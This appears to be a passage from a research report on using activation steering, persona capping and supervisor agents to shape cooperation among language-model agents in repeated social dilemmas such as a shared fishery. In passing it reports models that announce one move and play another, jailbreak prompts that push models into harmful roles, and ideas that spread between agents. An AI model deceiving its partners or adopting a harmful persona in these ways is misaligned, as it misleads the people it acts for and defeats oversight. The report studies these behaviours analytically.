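A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer computes thousands of activations for the token, which together define a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Many traits of a model's answers correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find the direction for generosity, a researcher collects generous and selfish answers to the same questions, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the selfish average from the generous one.

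Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (4, 5) over the generous answers and (1, 1) over the selfish ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a state h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how far the state lies along the direction of v. For the state (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Averaging over many answers removes most of what distinguishes one answer from another, such as its topic, but it keeps whatever regularly accompanies the trait. If the generous answers are also more polite, v will point partly toward politeness, so steering along v will also make the model more polite.

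Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis by comparing a model's answers as itself with its answers while playing characters. They generated 1,200 answers for each role and had GPT-4.1-mini judge how fully the model had adopted it. For the character side of the comparison, they used only answers in which the model had completely dropped its identity as an AI. Evaluators and consultants fall toward the assistant end of the axis, while bards, tricksters and ghosts fall toward the other end.

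### The capping rule and its calibration

Capping changes a state h at a chosen layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the cap. With a cap of 5, the state (2, 1) from the earlier example has a projection of 2, so min(2 − 5, 0) = −3 and the state becomes h + 3v = (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. The state (6, 3) has a projection of 6, so min(6 − 5, 0) = 0 and the state doesn't change. Ordinary steering at strength 3 would have moved both states, to projections of 5 and 9.

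This cap sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "floor" for the same operation and "cap" for an upper limit, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing studies that report capping.

Lu and colleagues found that models drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but only slightly in coding and writing help. A more capable model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of these four domains. The tested models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all without a system prompt. The pattern was the same for all three, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

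To choose a cap, they measured the projections of 912,000 answers that the models had given as themselves or in character, and compared caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving abilities, and is roughly where the assistant's average answer lies. The default assistant sits near one extreme of the range of roles, so they presumably counted the percentile from the assistant end.

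A cap at the assistant's average also affects activations within the normal range. If the model's ordinary answers spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below it, and the cap raises those, though often only a little. The intervention would therefore act much of the time even on an agent that never drifts.

Capping a single layer had little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped eight neighboring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, at every token. They report no capping results for Gemma. The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character, often a malicious one, and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They used the same prompts and benchmarks to help choose the capping setting, so the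 results would probably be somewhat weaker on new ones. None of the benchmarks involves another player.

Those prompts attack the persona at once instead of letting it drift. The evidence that capping stops gradual drift comes from a few conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with the cap on. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Uncapped Qwen encouraged the user, while capped Qwen hedged and suggested healthier behavior. The replay used the original user messages word for word, so the simulated user could not react to the new answers. That is reasonable for judging single replies, but it would not work in the fishery, where Fisher B's next catch depends on what Fisher A just did.

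### When the messages come from other agents

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the text of the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (R²), depending on the model, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model's position therefore depended mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away.

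This makes persona drift seem more like a response to changes in the conversation than a gradual deterioration. But the user's messages depended on the conversation so far, so some of the effect attributed to the user in the regression may have come indirectly from the model's earlier answers.

In a society of agents, the latest message often comes from another model. If Fisher B writes "take 25 tons each and the lake stays full", the message is close to a technical instruction, and A would probably stay near the assistant end of the axis. If B mourns the dying lake and asks A what it feels, A might answer in the same style, and B would then read that answer. The two agents could pull each other away from the assistant end. Capping A's activations would then reduce the drift in B too, so a researcher who capped only A and used B as an untreated comparison would underestimate the effect.

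Some evidence suggests that messages of the second kind spread well. *Mind Viruses* (2026) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to produce ideas that agents pass on to other agents, both in small teams working on a shared coding project and in chains of agents that met only briefly. Many of the successful ideas shared a vocabulary of consciousness, resonance and science-fiction role-play, whatever their content. This vocabulary is close to the philosophical talk that moved Lu and colleagues' models. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune, so researchers may be able to solve this problem in a simulation without access to the model's activations.

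A bare repeated game contains no such talk. The latest message is a line of moves and points from the harness, and the agent's state may stay above the cap for most of the run. Capping would then change little, and a researcher could conclude that it has no effect on cooperation when it had rarely acted. Logging how often the cap triggers and how much it raises the state would distinguish the two cases.

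Agents can also drift out of character during long stretches of technical work. The coding conversations that Lu and colleagues ran lasted at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tracked 23 models in far longer coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long, and found substantial persona drift in some. A few models began to drift almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly drifted at all. Lu and colleagues measured drift from activations and *ContextEcho* measured it from behavior, so the results don't directly contradict each other. In *ContextEcho*, inserting a single text anchor largely restored the assistant's manner, so a reminder is a natural comparison for any test of capping.

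### Altruism vectors in one-shot games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, toward altruism. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas and gave each one to the model under each of ten prefixes, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging selfishness. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs of answers in which the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one less than 50, and took the mean difference in activations at layer 20 of 28. During the games they added β times this vector to the activations.

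In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at β = 3. It also cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma as β rose. The vector seems to have made the model more generous in general, and some of that generosity led it to cooperate. Giving away more than half in the dictator game is not cooperation as social dilemmas define it, because the giver gains nothing from it even if everyone does the same.

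Steering in the other direction was much less effective. The model became slightly more self-interested down to β = −2, but with stronger negative steering it offered more money in the dictator game and in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations. The answers became less coherent beyond a strength of about 3 in either direction. Some contained grandiose language, some switched between English and Chinese, and some gave reasoning that did not match the choice.

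Negative steering does not always have a weak effect. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a steering vector from the dictator game and applied it to the trust game. The model invested 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles that also called for numbers, so it did not simply push every number up or down.

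Sun and Zhang's forgiveness results give more reason to doubt that an agent's writing shows how it will act. They built a second vector from answers about giving second chances and tested it on cases where the other player had already wronged the model. In the trust game, the model sounded more forgiving as steering strength increased, as rated by GPT-4.1-mini, but it sent less money. At high strength it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended a small, safe amount of about $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and stress what it could gain by investing. In the apology game, where the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back, increasing altruism steering from β = 0 to β = 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half.

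A persona intervention can therefore produce the intended tone, which is what developers usually check, but leave the agent's moves unchanged or shift them in the opposite direction. Researchers who study cooperation in steered agents have to count moves, and should be wary of a judge model that reads the agent's explanations.

Every choice in these experiments was a single decision, and the other player never responded to it. Some prompts described an earlier betrayal, but the model had not played through it. One of the six games involved a shared lake that collapses if two players together take more than 100 fish, which resembles a single round of the fishery. Sun and Zhang report altruism ratings for this game but analyze the amounts chosen only in the games where the model divides money.

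### Steered personalities in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In an earlier experiment with repeated play, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, up or down on each of the Big Five personality traits (*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*). The steered model then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a summary of all earlier rounds in its prompt. Each round was scored in prison years. Both players got one year if they cooperated and three if they defected. If only one defected, the defector went free and the cooperator got five years.

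Agreeableness had the largest effects. The figures are medians, as shares of the relevant decisions:

| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered toward agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a player who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates again after a random player returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects after a random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Announces one move and plays the other, partner altruistic | 0.70 | 0.00 |
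| Announces one move and plays the other, partner selfish | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The first row shows the downside of the others. Against a player who always defects, an agent that also always defects serves 30 years over ten rounds, while one that cooperates in four of those rounds serves 38 and gains nothing. The behaviors in the first and fourth rows would both raise a cooperation or honesty score, but of the two, most people would want only the fourth from an agent acting on their behalf.

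When both players were language models steered toward agreeableness, they served 60 percent fewer total years in prison than two unsteered players. Two players serve at least two years between them in any round, so for a 60 percent reduction to be possible, the unsteered pair must have averaged at least five years a round out of a possible six. They can have cooperated with each other in at most a quarter of the rounds. Steering therefore had a lot of room to help, and the same vector would produce a much smaller gain in a model that already cooperates. But players steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness served the most years individually, because some of their partners had been steered toward less accommodating traits.

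Like the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B toward forward-looking reasoning, this steering makes the model play in a way it did not on its own. It also changes how the model reacts to defection, which a single cooperation rate does not measure. An agent that hardly retaliates may cooperate 90 percent of the time with a friendly partner and lose badly to a hostile one.

*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) used a finer-grained approach in nearly 300,000 three-turn games per model. The researchers used a second network to split the activations into 16,384 features and steered along one at a time. Steering along a feature they labeled "sacrifice" changed the probability of defecting. They looked for features whose steering shifted the probabilities of the two moves, so the effect partly reflects that selection. The result is good evidence that activations can control the choice,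 but not that a direction chosen for another purpose, such as the Assistant Axis, would do so.

### Cooperation as a side effect of capping

The best reason to expect capping to raise cooperation is the Assistant Axis's effect on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. When steered toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and as friendly, kind or helpful. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, "generous" is also among the traits closest to the default assistant, and "narcissist" is among the roles furthest from it in Llama and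 Gemma.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Brookins and DeBacker that attributes GPT-4's humanlike cooperation to training on human feedback. If that training made models both assistant-like and cooperative, steering a model to be more assistant-like might also make it somewhat more cooperative.

Self-description is weak evidence about play, however. Sun and Zhang's forgiving model did not act as it described itself. A helpful assistant is also meant to help its user, and Fisher B is not the user. When the system prompt tells Fisher A to land the largest total catch, being a good assistant means pursuing that goal for whoever wrote the prompt. A capped agent might therefore be more faithful to an instruction to compete than an uncapped one, and cooperate less. It might also be reluctant to play a ruthless character, as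 capped Qwen was when Lu and colleagues told it to be a broker of inside information. Qwen accepted the role but steered its clients toward legal alternatives or refused them. Which tendency would dominate in the fishery probably depends on whether the system prompt presents competition as a task or as a villain's personality.

Let u be the direction for altruism in the same model, also of length one. Adding 3v to a state raises its projection on u by 3⟨v, u⟩, which is zero if the two directions are at right angles and 1.5 if ⟨v, u⟩ is 0.5. A large overlap would be a clear warning that a cap meant to preserve character also adds altruism. A small overlap would not rule out an effect, because later layers could still turn a change along v into more generous behavior. The published vectors can't be used to calculate the overlap, because Sun and Zhang worked with Qwen 2.5-7B and Lu and colleagues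 worked with other models.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for a different social behavior, deference to authoritative sources. It extracted a direction for deference and an assistant axis in five families of models. Their overlap ranged from −0.04 to 0.06, and removing the assistant axis entirely changed the rate of deference by at most 1.1 percentage points in the four reported tests. So the axis doesn't control everything a model does in response to others, and there is no strong reason to assume that it controls cooperation.

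A direct test would be fairly easy with Llama 3.3 70B, because Lu and colleagues have worked out which of its layers to cap and where to set the cap, and Liu and colleagues have measured how it plays four games at nine history lengths. The trust game with written reasoning would be a much better choice than the Prisoner's Dilemma without it. The model rarely cooperated in the former when it saw 80 rounds of history, but cooperated in 100 percent of rounds in the latter at every history length, so capping could not raise its cooperation there. If the model's activations in the trust game turned out to lie above the cap while it defected, then it had not drifted from its assistant character, and capping would not restore cooperation.

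No published experiment seems to have applied capping, or any other persona steering, to agents in a social dilemma that runs for hundreds of rounds. The closest work has other aims. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) steers the activations of agents in a team so that each keeps to its assigned role, but these agents share a task and have no reason to defect. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) uses three-player social dilemmas, with over 3,500 games, but its "steering" consists of system messages inserted before the model replies, which this report calls instruction re-injection.

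### Steering over long runs

It is also uncertain whether a steered model stays steered, or stays coherent, for that long. A model caches the internal states of earlier tokens and uses them to compute each new one. When a harness edits those states, the model computes later states from the edited ones, and the harness then edits the later states too, so the changes can build up.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test of this in 20-turn conversations where Qwen3-8B had to keep expressing a given concept. The researchers measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With contrastive activation addition, the method Sun and Zhang built on, this share fell from 36 to 10 percent because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. It fell from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt and from 93 to 80 percent with the researchers' own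 method. In a repeated game, repetitive loops would appear as garbled rounds.

*VERS* (2026) reports a more favorable result. It reduced a model's expressions of doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in a long answer. The effect was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the start, and repetition decreased. A random vector of the same length at the same places had almost no effect. The sparse edits may explain the more favorable result, since steering at every token gives the changes many more chances to accumulate. Capping is also sparse while an agent stays in character, but acts at nearly every token when the agent has drifted far.

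A third study, *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), compares steering a model toward an occupation with assigning the occupation in the prompt, over 30 turns and 18 conversations per condition. Steering did not make the role last longer. Steered models were ahead by 13.3 points in the last five turns, but the researchers chose that window after seeing their first results and treat the lead as only suggestive. Activation steering has not yet shown a clear advantage for keeping a model in a role over a sentence in the system prompt, which costs less and works with closed models.

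Steering strength is another problem, because doubling it need not double the effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports 1,800 runs of an agent that could use tools or ask the user for help. One vector was meant to make the agent use tools more readily. Without steering, the agent made no tool calls in 38 percent of scenarios. This rose to 58 percent at strength 2 and fell to 26 percent at strength 3. A researcher who tried only strength 2 would have concluded that the vector made the agent less likely to use tools. A cap has no strength setting, but its level and the number of capped layers play a similar role, so a cooperation study should vary both.

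### A cap set in English

Lu and colleagues extracted the axis and set the cap from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two independent English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. The similarity between English and the other languages averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

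They then measured where the model's ordinary answers, without an assigned character, fall relative to the English cap in each language. The average answer was above the cap in English and below it in all 30 other languages, furthest below in languages with little text on the web. The English cap would therefore leave the average English answer alone but alter the average answer in every other language tested.

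Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cap is 5 and the model's default state has a projection of 5.5 in English and 3 in Swahili. On an average token, an agent playing the fishery in English gets no push, while one playing in Swahili gets 2v added in round 1, before it could have drifted. Both runs have the same setting in the configuration file.

The steering direction transfers across languages better than the cap's threshold does. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages against a jailbreak that has it play a harmful character. Steering toward the assistant reduced harmful assistance from 51 to 23 percent of answers, and an axis extracted in the language of the conversation did better than the English one by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that mainly the cap's level needs recalibrating, but they inferred this from the model's projections and did not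 run a capped model in other languages. They also relied on machine translation that no human checked. It is unknown how much the extra push from a cap that has not been recalibrated would change the model's answers or its moves in a game.

Language affects play even without steering. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models played ten rounds of a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation tended to start higher in English and decline gradually, while in Vietnamese it often dropped steeply in the first few rounds. If a cap calibrated on English removed this gap, it might have made the Vietnamese agents more cooperative by changing their activations more, or it might have made the English ones less cooperative. Running both languages with and without the cap, and logging how much it changes the activations, would show which.

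Differences in steering settings are harder to notice than differences in prompt language. A cap at "the 25th percentile" refers to a distribution that depends on the model, the questions and the set of roles, so the same cap is not the same intervention in two different models. In a simulation that mixes models from several developers, this setting could correct some agents often and others almost never, and the resulting difference in behavior would look like a difference in character.

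### The assistant as the model's own disposition

A defender of capping can still argue that the capped model is the model itself and not a stand-in, because the axis comes from the model's own default answers and the cap is its own typical value. On this view, agreeableness steering pushes Mistral-Nemo toward a character it would not otherwise show, while capping only returns a model to the character it already has, which a long conversation may have obscured.

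The cross-language result is the clearest problem for this argument. The model's default in Swahili lies below the English cap, so capping in Swahili replaces that default with something closer to the model's English behavior. The argument can hold only if the researcher has calibrated the cap under the conditions of the run, including the language, role and probably type of task. In the fishery, the appropriate default is the model's behavior as Fisher A in the first few rounds, which may be quite different from its default on 240 general questions.

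Even a well-calibrated activation cap narrows the model's behavior. The variation in the assistant's answers is as much a property of the model as their average, and so is its tendency to drift from the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only loosely tethers models to that persona. If a model tends to leave the persona when another agent writes to it about consciousness, capping prevents researchers from observing that tendency. In a comparison of models, capping would therefore hide differences in how easily they drift.

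A more technical objection comes from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), which proves that, with probability one, no prompt could produce a steered model's activations in the same model unsteered. The proof covers vectors added by steering, and a cap also adds a vector whenever it triggers. But the proof concerns exact equality, and two states that differ very slightly can lead to the same catch. The result therefore rules out the claim that capping merely simulates a better prompt, but it is little evidence of whether the capped agent behaves like the uncapped one.

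Behavior can also help show whether a cap preserves the model's disposition or adds cooperation. In the first ten rounds, before the model has had time to drift, a cap that only preserves its disposition should leave its cooperation rate unchanged. If capped agents already cooperate more in those rounds than uncapped agents that read the same text, the cap is adding cooperation. A control with a random vector of equal length, triggered at the same moments, would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. Later in the run, a cap that preserves the disposition should keep the cooperation rate close to that of the early rounds for as long as the partner plays the same way. If the partner starts to overfish at round 60, the capped agent should respond as the uncapped agent does when its partner overfishes in round 5. If it instead stays calm and keeps taking 25 tons, the cap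 has made it more stable than the original model.

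## Experiments that add a supervisor or outside nudges

A supervisor agent acts from outside on what agents read, say or earn, and can influence a whole group at once, whereas an activation cap works inside one model. Developers usually add supervisors to prevent errors and stalls, and published tests of them don't measure cooperation. The direct evidence on cooperation comes from other kinds of outside help in social dilemmas: mediators, contracts and elected leaders.

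### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor with no instructions about cooperation can still change the cooperation rate, and how it does so depends on its powers. Suppose that a supervisor in the two-player fishery has only one job, to keep the run from breaking down:

| Power | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or filter messages | B writes "You lied, so I'm taking 40." The supervisor deletes this as off-topic. | A never sees the threat and has less reason to hold back. |
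| Tell an agent what to do next | The agents have discussed their boats for ten turns. The supervisor tells A to propose a quota. | The agents have an agreement to keep. |
| Reset an agent | A sends the same angry message five times. The supervisor restarts it with an empty history. | A forgets that B overfished. |
| Reward or punish | The supervisor fines any agent whose catch could end the run early. | Overfishing may no longer pay. |

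Getting agents to talk may be enough to make a difference, as the discussions after each harvest did in GovSim.

Resets, which Rath's simulated study used on drifting agents, can remove the threat of retaliation that makes cooperation worthwhile in a social dilemma. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a supervisor mistakes retaliation for a malfunction and resets A whenever A is about to defect. If A cooperates each time it starts afresh, B can defect in every round and earn 3 points each time, while A earns nothing and finishes with a cooperation rate of 100 percent. Other agents would cooperate less after a reset, as most models did when they had no history in Liu and colleagues' public goods and trust games.

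### Nudges toward milestones

To set up a simulation in AgentDynEx, the user describes a scenario and fills in a grid with columns for the agents, their actions, the locations and the condition that ends the run. Two more columns list milestones the run should reach and failure conditions that should trigger a repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests entries and the user edits them. In the classroom scenario, the milestones are the announcements of three homework assignments, and one failure condition is students trying to hand in work through an online portal that doesn't exist.

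GPT-4 plays the agents. When one of the 60-second checks finds a problem, the system either moves an agent or has one speak, whichever is less disruptive. If an agent speaks, the supervisor supplies the words, for example by having the professor say that homework 1 is due soon.

Ma and colleagues tested these nudges in seven scenarios, including a debate competition, a group of friends planning a trip, and roommates dividing chores. Each scenario had five milestones and three to seven agents. Some runs had no nudges, some had automatic ones, and in others a human operator decided when and how to nudge. They also tried each option with a revised setup, which the system produced by analyzing the log of an unnudged run and correcting the problems it found. They ran every scenario once under each of the six conditions, for 42 runs in all.

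They also recorded whether each completed milestone included at least one "notable dynamic", meaning something an agent did that fit its personality and goals but that nobody told it to do, such as cheating on homework.

| Nudging | Average milestones, original setup | Average milestones, revised setup | Completed milestones with notable dynamics, original setup | Same, revised setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
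| None | 0.71 | 1.14 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Automatic | 2.43 | 2.71 | 11 of 17 | 13 of 19 |
| Manual | 3.00 | 4.86 | 14 of 21 | 22 of 34 |

Nudged runs reached significantly more milestones with both setups. The human operator did significantly better than the automatic system only with the revised setup. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference in notable dynamics and concluded that nudges keep a simulation on track without suppressing spontaneous behavior.

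The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. The unnudged runs with the original setup completed only five milestones, too few to reveal even a large change. Three of those five included a notable dynamic. Even if only 4 of the 17 milestones in the automatically nudged runs had included one, the difference would not have been significant under the researchers' test, Fisher's exact test (p is about 0.27). Three of the paper's authors did the scoring, and they knew the project's aims.

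The measure also excludes whatever agents do outside a completed milestone. In the earlier trial of 28 runs without a supervisor, 16 showed notable dynamics, and only 4 of those finished successfully. The other 12 included spontaneous behavior that led to no particular result, and a score based on completed milestones would have left out some of it. The measure also doesn't show whether nudges replaced one kind of spontaneous behavior with another.

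Ma and colleagues argue that agents remain autonomous because a nudge "changes what an agent observes, not what it must do". That is true of the agents who hear the professor's reminder, but not of the professor, who didn't choose to speak or choose the words. In the fishery, if a supervisor has B say "I took too much. I will go back to 25", A can respond as it likes, but B has made a promise it never decided to make. B may then keep the promise because it is in B's history.

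Milestones also limit which social outcomes a simulation can reach. Ma and colleagues give the example of a simulated couple whose milestones are dating, getting engaged and marrying. The couple can reach marriage in many ways, but a supervisor that treats a missing milestone as a stall will push a couple who are drifting apart back toward the wedding. The measured separation rate would then depend heavily on the supervisor.

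Something similar happened in the scenario where students pair up for assignments. The students kept forgetting whom they had agreed to work with and promised themselves to others. Without nudges, this went on until the run ended, but with them, the supervisor had the professor step in and help settle the pairs. If a researcher had measured cooperation by the share of promises kept, the nudged students would probably have scored better because the professor stepped in.

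A milestone can also require that cooperation fail. In a separate case study, five graduate students simulated classroom conflicts they knew from experience. One wanted a simulated student to become frustrated with a partner's poor work and go to the professor. In the first run, the professor intervened too early, so the participant moved the students' work out of the classroom. In the second run, the partner failed to show up, the student complained, and all five milestones were completed. The participant found this realistic, and it may well be, but the setup had made it much harder for the two students to resolve the problem early.

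Of the 17 automatic nudges in the case study, 12 moved the simulation toward its next milestone and 5 had no effect. Ma and colleagues report that none led to a different social outcome. The case study had no matching runs without nudges, so it can't show how the simulation would have gone otherwise. In one of the 42 test runs, the supervisor repeatedly pushed a group of friends to choose a destination while they were trying to discuss their budget. The human operator let them settle the budget first. The researchers acknowledge that the system follows the order of the milestones too rigidly.

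### Supervisors that work for task success

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SupervisorAgent, which watches teams of agents as they search the web, write code or solve mathematical problems. Calling a language model at every step would be expensive, so a simple program calls the supervisor when it detects explicit errors, repetitive actions or very long tool outputs. The supervisor then reads the task and the agent's recent steps. It can approve what the agent is doing, add a hint, replace the tool output with a cleaned version, or ask another agent to check a fact.

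On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, the supervisor reduced average token use per task by 29.68 percent, from about 528,000 to 371,000, including the tokens it used itself. The success rate was 50.91 percent with and without the supervisor. Cleaning long outputs contributed most to the reduction, which fell to 15.96 percent when that function was removed. Removing error correction lowered the success rate to 47.88 percent. Token use also fell on five other benchmarks, with accuracy rising on three and dropping slightly on two.

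The same triggers could misfire in a repeated game. An agent that has taken 25 tons for 88 rounds in a row is doing what stable cooperation requires, but a program that checks for repetition might flag it. The supervisor could then approve the behavior or suggest trying something new. Cleaning the history could also remove the line about round 60, when B overfished. Lin and colleagues found that cleaning can go too far even in web searches, where details that seem useless, such as a page's HTML structure or a sign that text was cut off, help agents decide what to do next.

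Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor to catch subtler problems, such as an agent that keeps searching for information it already has. After each step, the supervisor answers a yes-or-no question about whether to intervene. Its priority score v is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The chance p that it steps in then follows from

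p / (1 − p) = [v / (1 − v)] ÷ [τ / (1 − τ)]

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. With v = 0.8, the supervisor steps in 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 31 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.9. When it does, it reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences. The agent sees the note only for its next action, under a heading that tells it to follow the note.

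The yes-or-no question is whether the next action will strongly influence the final outcome, not whether the agent has drifted. Training rewards the supervisor for recognizing moments when a note changes the result most, for better or worse. In the fishery, such a moment might come just after B overfishes, when A's reaction could decide the next hundred rounds, so a single note could determine most of the cooperation rate. The number of corrections for each model is still useful to report, but it would not show how much one note mattered. The note also disappears from A's context while the catch it prompted stays in the history, so A would later read a record of its own restraint without the reason for it.

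The supervisor was a version of Qwen3-8B, and the agents it supervised answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They had trained the supervisor with a Qwen2.5-7B agent and then used it with three other models without further training:

| Agent | F1 alone | F1 with supervisor | Gain |
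|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.70 | 49.36 | +6.66 |
| Phi-4 | 35.35 | 41.27 | +5.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.14 | 48.92 | +15.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.58 | 39.59 | +12.01 |

Llama-3.1-8B scores below Phi-4 when both work alone and well above it when both have the supervisor. The supervisor reverses their order, as the reminder does in the invented example in the second section. These scores measure question answering, so they don't show that cooperation rates would change in the same way, but they make it risky to assume that a shared supervisor affects all models equally.

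Results also depended on whether the supervisor had been trained. In a team of five agents (a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer), the supervisor reviewed every message before the next agent received it, and could pass it on, attach a note or send it back for revision. The trained supervisor raised the team's average F1 by 5.34 points. The same model without the training lowered it by 7.14 points and increased agent turns from 9.2 to 24.1 per task.

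Both papers measure success and cost but not willingness to cooperate. Their tasks could hardly measure it, because all the agents work toward the same answer and none gains by letting the others down. Shen and colleagues describe verifiers that keep rejecting good answers, and they interpret this as an agent putting its own role ahead of the group's goal. But the verifier gains nothing by rejecting an answer, and it may just be bad at judging them. A higher F1 could reflect either better judgment or greater concern for the team.

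### Mediators, contracts and elected leaders

*CoopEval* tests outside help in games where agents do have a reason to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues used the same four games as the memory-curse experiment and six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximize its own points and had the models play in all combinations, three times each. Without help, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80 percent of cases.

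A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that delegates its move, following a plan the agents know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A earns 2 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B doesn't delegate, A earns the same by delegating as by defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

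A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between players. Suppose anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Cooperating is therefore the better move whatever the other player does.

Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, all the agents voted on the proposals, and they then played under the winner. The table also includes repeated play and two reputation systems, in which agents met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past games. A payoff of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating.

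| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the partners' own partners | 0.23 | n/a |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | n/a |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the average payoff after 1,000 steps of a simulated process in which better-earning models become more common. The process drives out the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but with a mediator, a contract or repeated play, it mainly drives out the models that failed to take advantage of the mechanism.

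These figures are payoffs, which don't translate directly into cooperation rates because an agent can score low by being generous. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it could earn if everyone cooperated without side payments, because other agents paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers describe as sometimes overly nice, averaged more than Qwen3-30B with a mediator (0.86 to 0.58) but less with contracts (0.56 to 0.78), although the uncertainty around both contract figures is large.

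When another model classified the agents' written reasons, the most common ones for cooperating were maximizing their own score and playing a strategic equilibrium, so the experiment isn't evidence of hidden goodwill. The agents had the same goal with and without a mediator, and their behavior changed because the mediator made cooperating the better way to pursue it.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) tests elected leaders, whose role is similar to a supervisor agent's. It extends GovSim with elections in which agents choose a leader's policy by plurality vote, and compares these groups with groups that have fixed or appointed leaders or no leader. Group welfare and survival were highest under elected policies. Leaders who aimed to maximize the group's reward also tended to be more cooperative, which suggests that a leader's aim matters as well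 as its presence.

### Whose cooperation it is

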